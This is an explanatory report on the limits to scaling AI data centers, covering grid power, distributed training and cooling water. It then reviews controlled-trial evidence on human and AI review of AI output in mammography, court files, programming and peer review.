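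Solar power is most plentiful when power is already cheap. Solar output in Texas peaked at 29.8 gigawatts in 2025, up from 4 in late 2020. Over roughly the same period, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93 to 39 percent of its value in the most expensive hour. To run through the night on solar alone, a data center would need far more than four hours of storage. Home panels and batteries avoid the connection queue and take only weeks or months to install, but Works in Progress calculates that offsetting one two-gigawatt data center would take nearly 175,000 households.

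Developers can also build beside existing power plants that rarely run. Epoch AI found 23 gas plants in the eastern half of the country with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. One of them, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of what it could in a year. But the grid needs these plants when demand peaks, so a data center next door would have to cut its power use or run on batteries during those hours. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be ready to supply data centers, and uses them only to show roughly where power might be available.

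### Spreading training across sites

Few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer, but many can supply a few hundred megawatts. If a developer could train one model at many sites at once, it would need much less power at each. Epoch AI worked out what a 10-gigawatt training run spread over the 23 gas plants would require.

The method is data parallelism. Every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of training data. Each site calculates how the weights should change, then the sites exchange and combine their results, and all make the same update before starting the next batch.

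The distance between sites slows a training run only if exchanging updates takes long compared with the calculation. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion weights, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That requires about 1.8 million updates, so a 100-day run has 4.8 seconds for each one. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber that link the sites. Sending the updates takes longer, and the whole exchange takes about 0.22 seconds over a connection of 6,000 trillion bits a second. Even if the chips did nothing during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

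The connection would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but at $410 million it would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) takes the opposite view, rating training as the least portable kind of AI work because thousands of chips must stay synchronized. Both views can be right about different parts of the job. Chips that share the calculations for a single layer exchange data constantly and must sit close together, so Epoch AI keeps those groups inside one site. Only the combined updates travel between sites, once every few seconds. Nvidia has tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-weight model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The test is good evidence that the method works, but coordinating 23 sites would be much harder.

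More sites also mean more equipment that can fail and more local permits to obtain. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can find enough power, and to spread out for projects above 10 gigawatts. Training across sites makes the power limit at each location less important but doesn't reduce the total electricity needed.

### Power swings during training

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait together while they exchange data, so the whole building's power use can rise and fall within seconds. The grid connection has to carry the highest draw, not the average. A site that swings between 60 and 100 megawatts and averages 80 needs a 100-megawatt connection and, on average, leaves a fifth of it unused. If batteries smoothed out the swings completely, the same connection could supply 25 percent more chips. Dry cooling also raises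 the highest draw in hot weather.

Grid operators limit how quickly a large user may change its draw, because power plants need time to respond. According to Song and colleagues, the limit is 10 megawatts a minute in Alberta and up to 60 in Denmark. If a 300-megawatt training run crashes, the chips stop almost at once, but the site has to reduce its draw over 30 minutes in Alberta or 5 in Denmark. Batteries would have to absorb the excess power, which comes to 75 megawatt-hours in Alberta and 12.5 in Denmark.

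Many data centers already have batteries that take over when the grid fails, and these are in use for less than 0.1 percent of their working lives. Song and colleagues cite research that found that they are a cost-effective way to smooth AI workloads. The same limits apply to flexible demand, because a large site that drops off the grid too abruptly at the peak could cause the kind of local voltage problem the operator wanted to avoid.

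### Local opposition

Local officials can still block a project that has found power. Latitude Media cites a count by the firm Data Center Watch, which found that local officials had delayed or blocked at least 16 projects, worth $64 billion in total, because of opposition. At Epoch AI's costs per gigawatt, those projects would total about 3 gigawatts if the $64 billion includes chips and about 7 if it doesn't. Officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho have also turned to moratoria, which block projects that haven't been proposed yet.

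Electricity is one of the main complaints about data centers. Residents in Pennsylvania have objected to a power company's contracts with data centers because they fear higher bills and damage to farmland and the environment. Generating power from gas on site avoids some of the strain on the grid but can worsen relations with neighbors. Researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in neighborhoods near xAI's Memphis site after the company installed gas turbines.

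A moratorium is easier to lift than a transmission line is to build, because officials can end it with a vote. But it is harder to predict, and developers can't avoid it by ordering equipment early.

### Chips waiting for power, and power waiting for chips

Finished data centers without power and chips idle for lack of it would be the clearest evidence that power is the bottleneck. Song and colleagues write that some completed data centers can't connect to the grid, but they don't name any. The best-known case is Microsoft, which admitted in late 2025 that it might have chips it couldn't plug in. Stonepeak, an investment firm arguing for faster permits, says in *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America* that Microsoft has disclosed an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders it can't fill because of power constraints. That backlog doesn't show how many chips are idle.

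Idle buildings are also a poor measure of the shortage. A developer who expects a seven-year wait for power will start construction later, choose another region or give up, and none of these leaves an empty building. Idle chips appear mainly when power arrives later than planned. Such delays may become more common, since Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expected 50 to 60 percent of data center projects to miss the one- to two-year timeline that companies hope for.

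The evidence that power is ready before the chips comes mainly from TSMC's site inspections and what its customers told it. But TSMC mostly hears from companies that are ready to buy chips. A developer still waiting for a substation has less reason to order them, so TSMC's customers probably have better access to power than the industry as a whole.

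## Water in utility records

Data centers can remove heat using electricity, water or both, so operators facing a long wait for a larger grid connection have good reason to seek more water. Evaporative cooling saves power, but it uses most of its water on the few days when the local utility has the least to spare.

### How evaporation removes heat

A dry cooler can only cool the servers' water to a few degrees above the air temperature. Evaporative cooling can go lower, because water absorbs heat as it evaporates. Its limit is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach through evaporation. Han and colleagues give typical loop temperatures of 29°C for air-cooled servers and about 40°C for liquid-cooled ones. At 38°C and 20 percent humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 21°C, so an evaporative cooler could keep a loop at 29°C without electric chillers, but a dry cooler could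 not.

Each liter of water that evaporates absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing all the heat from 100 megawatts of computing equipment by evaporation would take about 0.94 million gallons per day (MGD). Han and colleagues estimate that such a site needs 0.5 to 2.5 MGD of peak capacity. The low end is for liquid-cooled servers that need water only in hot weather. The high end is for cooling towers, which evaporate water all year, and includes a safety margin and the roughly one-quarter of the water that goes down the drain instead of evaporating.

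Designs that save the most water over the year often have the sharpest peaks. Many newer sites cool with air alone until the weather gets too hot, then add water for perhaps 5 to 15 percent of the year. This reduces the yearly total far more than the peak, so the peaking factor rises.

| Place | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, Oregon | 2.2 | Utility records for the surrounding zone |
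| Northern Virginia, many sites | 3.5–3.7 | Estimate from utility data |
| West Des Moines, Iowa | 6.5 | Monthly records, adjusted to a daily peak |
| Leesburg, Virginia | 8 | Planned peak and the company's regional average |
| Prince William County, Virginia | 10 | Utility records, 2024 |
| Wisconsin, one site | 30 | Planned peak and average |

The finding that the factor often reaches 6 is therefore based on a handful of places, and few of the figures are daily measurements. At the Iowa site, water use in the peak month was 4.3 times the monthly average. Han and colleagues multiplied that by 1.5, the minimum that regulators use to convert a monthly peak into a daily one.

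### How much new capacity data centers need

Han and colleagues based their national estimate on the 2024 sustainability reports of 12 data center companies. The reports cover about 86 percent of computing load at the largest cloud companies, but only 22 percent at companies that rent out data center space. The researchers combined water use per kilowatt-hour with growth forecasts from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to estimate average daily withdrawals. They then multiplied these by a peaking factor of 4.5 rather than 6, because sites don't all peak together.

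| Water use per unit of computing | Data center growth | Average withdrawal in 2030 (MGD) | New capacity needed, 2024–2030 (MGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2024 level | Low | 223 | 697 |
| Stays at 2024 level | High | 402 | 1,451 |
| Falls 10% a year | Low | 118 | 227 |
| Falls 10% a year | High | 214 | 604 |

For comparison, New York City supplies about 1,000 MGD on an average day. The results are proportional to the peaking factor, so a factor of 6 would raise the first range to about 930–1,930 MGD.

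The range of 227 to 604 MGD for strong water savings is probably too low. It assumes that water use per unit of computing falls by 47 percent in six years while the peaking factor stays at 4.5. If companies save water mainly by using it on fewer days, the peaking factor will rise. At a factor of 8.5, the savings would not reduce the capacity needed in 2030.

Under the same forecasts, data centers account for only 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals by American public water systems in 2030. These percentages are based on national yearly averages, but each utility has to meet its own peak-day demand with its own pipes. In the latest national survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people averaged 0.84 MGD of spare treatment capacity. A single 100-megawatt site could use all of that, and a surplus in another state would not help because water is hard to move over long distances.

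Data centers also evaporate about 75 percent of the water they take, compared with about 12 percent for public water users on average. They would therefore account for 4 to 7 percent of the water that public systems consume rather than return to rivers or aquifers.

Han and colleagues estimate that new water capacity costs $10 million to $40 million per million gallons per day (MGD). Supplying a one-gigawatt site that needed 5 to 25 MGD would cost the utility $50 million to $1 billion, at most about 4 percent of the roughly $24 billion for the building and chips. A technology company can afford that more easily than a small town can. The delay is harder to solve with money, since finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years.

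### Measuring the burden on one utility

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* introduces the Water Consumption Impact (WCI) index. It measures how much water a site evaporates on its peak day as a share of the most its utility can deliver:

WCI = (W/K) × r × PF

W is the site's average daily withdrawal, K is the utility's maximum daily capacity, r is the share of the water that evaporates, and PF is the peaking factor.

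| Site | Company | Utility capacity (MGD) | Peaking factor | WCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana | Meta | 4.6 | 6.3 | 134% |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa | Google | 30 | 6.5 | 60% |
| Mayes County, Oklahoma | Google | 10 | 2.5 | 57% |
| The Dalles, Oregon | Google | 4.5 | 2.2 | 49% |
| Douglas County, Georgia | Google | 8 | 2.5 | 31% |
| Racine County, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2 | 30 | 27% |
| Botetourt County, Virginia | Google | 28 | 2.5 | 14% |
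| Midlothian, Texas | Google | 36 | 2.5 | 3.5% |
| Memphis, Tennessee | xAI | 258 | 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Henderson, Nevada | Google | 900 | 2.5 | 0.2% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in utility size. Henderson's site withdraws almost as much water as the planned Lebanon site would on an average day, but the system serving Henderson's site has nearly 200 times the capacity.

The individual scores are rough because six of the ten peaking factors are default values and the Council Bluffs factor comes from the West Des Moines site. With the usual default of 2.5, Council Bluffs would score 23 percent instead of 60 percent.

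The index also understates the load on pipes and treatment plants, which have to deliver all the water a site withdraws, including the part that doesn't evaporate. Without r, The Dalles would score 62 percent. K is total capacity, and other customers may already use most of it, so a utility can be unable to serve a site that scores well below 100 percent.

Northern Virginia's index depends heavily on the choice of K. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* gives the region an index of 1.9 percent by comparing its data centers with three large utilities that can deliver 800 MGD. But Loudoun Water, which serves about 4,000 megawatts of data centers, has a drinking-water capacity of only 70 MGD. Its data centers withdrew 10.9 MGD at their 2024 peak, equal to about 16 percent of that capacity, although some of the water was reclaimed.

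Most of those data centers already use dry cooling. Han and colleagues calculate that they would need 20 to 50 MGD if they all switched to evaporative cooling, while the utility had less than 30 MGD to spare in 2022. Utility records don't show this unmet demand, so a local water shortage can appear in them as low water use.

### Newton County: a shortage that depends on the forecast

*Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* (Tan, July 2025) reported that Meta's data center in Newton County, Georgia, used about 500,000 gallons of water a day. Nine more companies had applied to build there, some asking for up to 6 million gallons a day. The head of the local water authority said, "We just don't have the water." A local mayor expected water rates to rise 33 percent in two years, and the article warned of a water deficit by 2030.

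Newton County's *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024) is less alarming. If demand is high, the county would exceed its permitted yearly average by 0.6 to 1.9 million gallons per day in 2030, depending on how much water industrial users reuse. It wouldn't run short on peak days until 2035 or 2040. If demand is low, it would have no shortfall of either kind before 2045. The county would therefore reach its yearly limit before its peak-day limit, while the usual argument about data centers is that peak days become a limit first.

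The plan's main text names a Rivian car factory and a Takeda drug plant as large new users, and it predates the applications that Tan described. An expansion due in early 2027 would raise the county's peak capacity to 39.5 MGD. In 2030, that would leave 4.6 MGD spare on the peak day if demand is high and 15.2 MGD if it is low. A single request for 6 MGD would be too large in the high-demand case but would fit easily in the low-demand case. Before the expansion, the county could have served at most one such request.

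Tan also described homes near Meta's site whose wells failed after construction began. Meta told Fortune (2026) that a study it commissioned had found no connection. Private wells don't use the utility's capacity, so the dispute isn't evidence about that limit.

Utilities can also lose track of large users. In Fayetteville, Georgia, where residents complained of low water pressure, a data center used nearly 30 million gallons before it received a bill, according to *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026).

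### Lebanon: a planned site and yesterday's pipes

Lebanon's score of 134 percent compares a data center that Meta is still building with the city's water system before its expansion. The score falls to 25 percent against the 25 MGD of new supply planned for the surrounding industrial district.

Meta (2026) says the site will use "zero water for a majority of the year", yet Meta has secured 8 million gallons per day (MGD) of peak capacity. Both can be true if the site needs water only in hot weather. Han and colleagues estimate from Meta's existing data centers that the site will average no more than 1.27 MGD, which implies a peaking factor (the ratio of peak to average use) of at least 6.3. Meta's agreement with the city lists an average of 4 MGD, which would make the factor 2.

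Indianapolis's water utility plans to send Lebanon up to 2 million gallons a day by 2027, 10 million by 2028 and 25 million by 2031, according to Mirror Indy (2026). Businesses in the district are supposed to repay the cost of about $550 million.

The schedule suggests that Meta's site could be delayed less than Han and colleagues warn. They say it may not run at full capacity until 2031. The five other users in the district whose agreements they list would need about 2.9 MGD at their peaks, which would leave Meta about 7 of the 10 MGD due in 2028, close to its full allocation. ENR reports that construction only began in February 2026, so the site may not need much water before 2028. Wastewater could be the tighter limit, because Meta's agreement includes 4 MGD of wastewater capacity and Lebanon doesn't plan to start building its treatment expansion until 2028.

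### What water is worth in power

Han and colleagues quote Amazon as saying that evaporative cooling at its planned Louisiana data centers will reduce electricity demand at the summer peak by 25 to 35 percent. If so, a site that needs 100 megawatts with dry cooling would need 65 to 75 with evaporative cooling. The same grid connection could then support 1.33 to 1.54 times as much computing.

That is a large saving compared with the overheads that companies report. Engineers measure overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google's evaporatively cooled sites report yearly averages of about 1.1. If such a site also had a PUE of 1.1 on the hottest afternoon, Amazon's claim would imply a PUE of 1.47 to 1.69 with dry cooling, meaning that cooling and other overhead would use about half to two-thirds as much power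 as the computers.

Few operators publish overheads for the hottest hours, so the claim is hard to check directly. The closest comparison is between two Nevada data centers run by one company. Over a year, the one that relied mainly on dry cooling had a PUE 6.4 to 10.2 percent higher. If the whole difference arose in the hottest fifth of the year, the gap in those months would average 32 to 51 percent, close to Amazon's claim. Spread over half the year, it would average only 13 to 20 percent.

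Another problem is that sources apply the same percentage to different things. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes 25 to 35 percent as the saving in cooling power, not in the whole site's power. The difference is large:

| Basis | Computing on the same connection, compared with dry cooling |
|---|---|
| Amazon's 25–35%, applied to the whole site | 1.33–1.54 times |
| PUE ratios from a review of cooling studies | 1.25–1.40 times |
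| PUE falls by 0.15, from 1.30 to 1.15 | 1.13 times |
| 25–35% of cooling power only, if dry cooling uses a quarter of the site's power | 1.07–1.10 times |
| Nevada sites, yearly average | 1.06–1.10 times |

Amazon's range is most plausible for sites that would otherwise run chillers through a heat wave. Liquid-cooled AI servers should gain less because their cooling water can be warmer, although about a fifth of their heat still goes into the air, which must be kept cooler. For a new AI site, a gain of 10 to 30 percent seems more likely than 33 to 54 percent.

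A company without enough water could also install the extra chips and slow them down in hot weather. Even on Amazon's figures, it would have to cut computing by 25 to 35 percent for perhaps 5 to 15 percent of the year, losing about 1 to 5 percent of the year's computing. That loss matters less for training than for answering users.

### Will water decide where data centers go?

The consulting firm E3 forecast in December 2025 that within five years water would matter more than access to power in choosing sites. Han and colleagues cite the forecast and give reasons to take it seriously. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and unlike power utilities they can't draw on a regional network. Companies can avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but drilling wells or drawing from a river requires environmental reviews and water rights.

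The main objection is that data centers can do without most of this water. According to company reports from 2024, one large cloud company used 1.13 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing and another used 0.14, yet their yearly PUEs were almost the same, at 1.09 and 1.08. Differences in climate may explain part of this, and yearly averages hide the summer peak. Still, a data center can use little water without using much more electricity over the year.

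Examples in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* also suggest that saving water can be cheap. In California, switching to dry cooling saved 3.4 million gallons a month and raised total costs by 0.7 percent. A hybrid system tested for two years used about half as much water without losing energy efficiency. Southern Nevada has banned evaporative cooling in new developments, and Google switched a planned site in Uruguay to air cooling after a drought and public opposition.

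A data center with "closed-loop" cooling can still lose water to evaporation. The term usually means that the same water circulates past the servers, but the facility also has to release the heat outdoors. It avoids evaporation only if it uses dry coolers outside, which work best with warm-water loops. Meta's Lebanon site has a closed loop and a reservation for 8 million gallons of water per day.

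E3's forecast therefore seems unlikely for the country as a whole. A site can replace nearly all of its cooling water by using more electricity, but extra water can only help it get more out of its existing grid connection. Water is most likely to be the deciding limit where power is also short, as it might be in a hot, dry region whose grid has no spare capacity.

### Reclaimed water and relief for the grid

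Treated wastewater can replace drinking water in cooling systems. Amazon's cloud business uses it at 24 data center locations. Each gallon saves a gallon of drinking water, but the site needs a treatment plant nearby with water to spare. Newton County is adding a plant to supply industry with 2.1 million gallons per day (MGD) of reclaimed water, and the plant can be expanded to 5.5 MGD. In the county's high-demand forecast, reuse reduces the 2030 shortfall from 1.9 to 0.6 MGD. Reclaimed water still evaporates, so less of it returns to rivers for users downstream.

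Han and colleagues also propose a "water battery", in which data centers would evaporate water for cooling when the grid is under strain and switch to dry cooling when power is plentiful, such as around midday in places with a lot of solar power. For a 100-megawatt computing load, they estimate that the water capacity would cost $12.5 million to $62.5 million. Generators to supply the 30 megawatts it saves would cost $37 million to $71 million.

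That comparison probably favors water too much. A PUE reduction of 0.15 saves 15 megawatts at a load of 100 megawatts. They reach 30 megawatts by assuming that the site reserves twice the power it uses on average, but they don't double the water capacity to match. Generators for 15 megawatts would cost about $19 million to $35 million, and water would be cheaper only toward the low end of its cost range.

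A site that needs 1 MGD for round-the-clock evaporative cooling would use about 170,000 gallons if it ran that cooling for only four hours a day. It could store that much water in a tank and refill it overnight, so it would need only about a sixth of the pipe and treatment capacity. That capacity would cost roughly $1.7 million to $6.7 million, plus the cost of the tank. This works only if the grid can power dry cooling for the other 20 hours, which is least certain in a long heat wave.

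## Human review in controlled trials

The figure of ten minutes per contract summary in the earlier example was invented. To find out how much a person can check, researchers have to randomly assign similar work to people with and without AI help, then record both the time they take and the mistakes they miss. Time alone is misleading, because a reviewer can always go faster by checking less. Few trials record both time and missed mistakes. The best evidence comes from reviews of breast X-rays and court files, and there is much less evidence on code.

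### A trial with 106,000 women

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard practice or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reported the final results.

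In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so the software never cleared a woman on its own. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

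The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last.

| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

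Radiologists also did much less reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a 44.3 percent reduction in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women and almost the same figure for the full trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader under the assignment rule. The average examination therefore needed 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45 percent fewer, so the saving came from dropping second readings rather than from faster reading. If every reading takes the same time, the same radiologists could screen about 1.8 times as many women.

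The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, not from a large fall in missed cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI screening found roughly 74 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths. The gain appeared for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is some evidence that the extra findings mattered.

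Removing almost half of the readings did not noticeably increase missed cancers. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept at most 20 percent more interval cancers in the AI group. The final estimate was 12 percent fewer, with a margin of error extending to 18 percent more, which was still within the limit.

Screening suits this kind of trial because the task hardly changes. Every radiologist answers the same question about the same kind of image, and biopsies and later diagnoses show which readings were wrong. Contracts and programs vary far more, and some of their mistakes are never found. The trial also took almost five years from the first participant to the last result, and a coding assistant would be several generations out of date by then. Mammography software changes too, but newer versions don't necessarily find more of the cancers that readers miss. One update raised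 the share of screen-detected cancers with the top risk score from 87.1 to 93.5 percent, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45 percent.

### Checking court files

When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor after checking the paperwork. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that recommends whether to count each requirement as satisfied and quotes the passage it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review real cases with or without the system, for up to ten minutes each.

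Students with AI took 25.9 percent less time per requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49. They also made the right decision about 94 percent of the time instead of 88, which almost halved their mistakes. At that speed, a reviewer could check about 35 percent more cases in a day.

The gains were largest when students had to search many pages for one fact. Mistakes about the balance owed fell by 62 percent, because checking a quoted passage is quicker than finding it. When students had to compare the amounts in two documents, mistakes fell by only 5 percent.

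But AI may have mattered less than extra time and a checklist. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none for the defects the study examined, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. In the experiment, students without AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects, and students with AI rejected 9. The students had a checklist and more time than court staff, and they knew researchers were testing them. A court might therefore catch more bad cases with a checklist and a few extra minutes than with software.

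The students added little to the AI's accuracy. They were right 94 percent of the time, and would have been right about 93 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. They corrected most of the AI's mistakes, so they must also have overruled it many times when it was right.

### Programmers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, the research group METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers had expected to save 24 percent of their time and still believed afterward that they had saved 20 percent.

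METR also labeled screen recordings and found that, on tasks with AI, programmers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, this work would take about 11 of the 119 minutes. Some of that effort was wasted, because programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of its output. The trial measured how long checking took but didn't count the bugs programmers missed, so it gives no error rate.

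Those results are now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no time saved.

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. The results are even weaker evidence about checking than the first trial's, because some programmers now ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, so METR couldn't reliably measure the time they spent on each task. METR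 is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks.

Surveys are easier to run than controlled trials, but their results are less credible. In May 2026, the typical respondent to a METR survey reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew how wrong the first trial's participants had been.

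*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) describes a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers that tested review more directly. An AI assistant shortened the average code review by 23 percent and the review time per line by 40 percent. These figures don't include an error rate, so they can't show whether engineers checked the code more efficiently or less carefully.

Careful reading may also have become less common since 2025. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who use AI to write code, only 25 percent said they read every line before running it. Nearly all had accepted code and later found a subtle bug in it, and those who read more carefully reported this less often. METR's figure of 75 percent came from a different group, experienced maintainers, so the drop may not be a trend.

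### Trusting AI too much or too little

A reviewer who simply follows AI advice is a weak safeguard. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In an experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers were right 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

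The absence of a warning can also mislead people. In a smaller study, ten British screening readers normally detected 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed, but 39 percent when they could see that the AI had flagged nothing.

Neither study shows how often this happens in practice. In the first study, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in real screening, and no patient's care depended on the answers. MASAI is better evidence about the overall effect because its results include any mistakes radiologists made by trusting the software, and interval cancers still didn't rise.

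People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the US military academy West Point and members of the public on an identification task. Both groups dismissed correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76 percent on difficult diagnoses with the chatbot GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it, so it is harder than checking a marked spot on an X-ray. That may be why the physicians didn't benefit, but the trial didn't test this explanation.

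How much people rely on AI depends partly on how easy it is to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra effort. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know the answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy only partly helped. This reluctance is a particular problem for review, because firms often rely on reviewers to pass doubtful cases to somebody more qualified.

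Training doesn't reliably prevent physicians from being misled by AI errors. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received chatbot suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

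Warnings about specific cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT on six cases. Its advice contained serious errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both aids together, so the traffic light may not explain the whole difference.

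Relying on AI might also make reviewers worse at working without it. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so differences in the patients or the season may explain the drop.

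### AI reviewers for AI-written code

The shortage of human reviewers would matter less if AI could also do the checking. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI review on 90 patches (proposed changes to a program) written by AI agents. All 90 passed the standard tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. Three of Anthropic's models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The table gives results for the largest and smallest models.

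| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

More computing helped, but the benefit shrank quickly. Opus wrote about twice as many tokens at medium effort as at low effort and caught 11 more wrong patches. At high effort, it wrote about 30 percent more tokens than at medium and caught one more wrong patch.

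Shen and colleagues estimate that about a sixth of such patches are wrong. Out of 1,000 patches, Opus at high effort would reject about 139 and accept 861, of which 76 would be wrong. A firm whose programmers checked only the rejected patches would avoid 86 percent of the checking but release those 76. To catch them, the programmers would have to check the 861 accepted patches too, and the AI review would have saved them little work.

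The real error rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the stricter test may require something the programmer wasn't asked to do. Without those patches, the experiment no longer clearly shows that high effort beats low effort. Shen also develops an AI code review tool, though these results do little to promote it.

### Mistakes that several reviewers share

Running the same model again is unlikely to help much. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews, and every verdict stayed the same. Different models help more, because they miss partly different things. If two reviewers each catch a share d of mistakes, and their misses are independent, together they catch

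1 − (1 − d)²

so two reviewers that each catch 71 percent would together catch about 92 percent.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and all of them together found 93, barely more than two independent reviewers as good as the best system would have found. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6 percent of planted errors and all the models together caught 83.3 percent. Combining systems helped less than combining equally good, independent reviewers would have, partly because the other systems were weaker than the best one. The systems probably also missed many of the same errors.

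In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Errors that take specialist knowledge to spot may be another common blind spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests in which AI reviewers found every textbook programming bug. When spotting a bug required knowledge of the program's field, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the field and the model. In one function, the AI flagged something else in all five reviews and declared the faulty code correct.

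Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varied how obvious the planted errors were in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The three strongest systems found 57 to 73 percent of the subtlest errors, while two open-weights reviewers missed more than 95 percent of errors of all kinds.

Each extra AI reviewer uses computing capacity and produces false alarms that somebody has to sort out. Litvak didn't count those false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI system had flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 83 percent of them. That is about five flags per paper, one of them false. The system found only 60 percent of planted mistakes, so an author who fixed everything it flagged would still have many left.

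Some scientists use AI to check AI reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One noted that a human reviewer would never have opened the raw code in which an AI had found a serious fault. In several comments on such findings, the scientist reported checking them with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. If the AI reviewer and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, this kind of check is less reliable than it seems.

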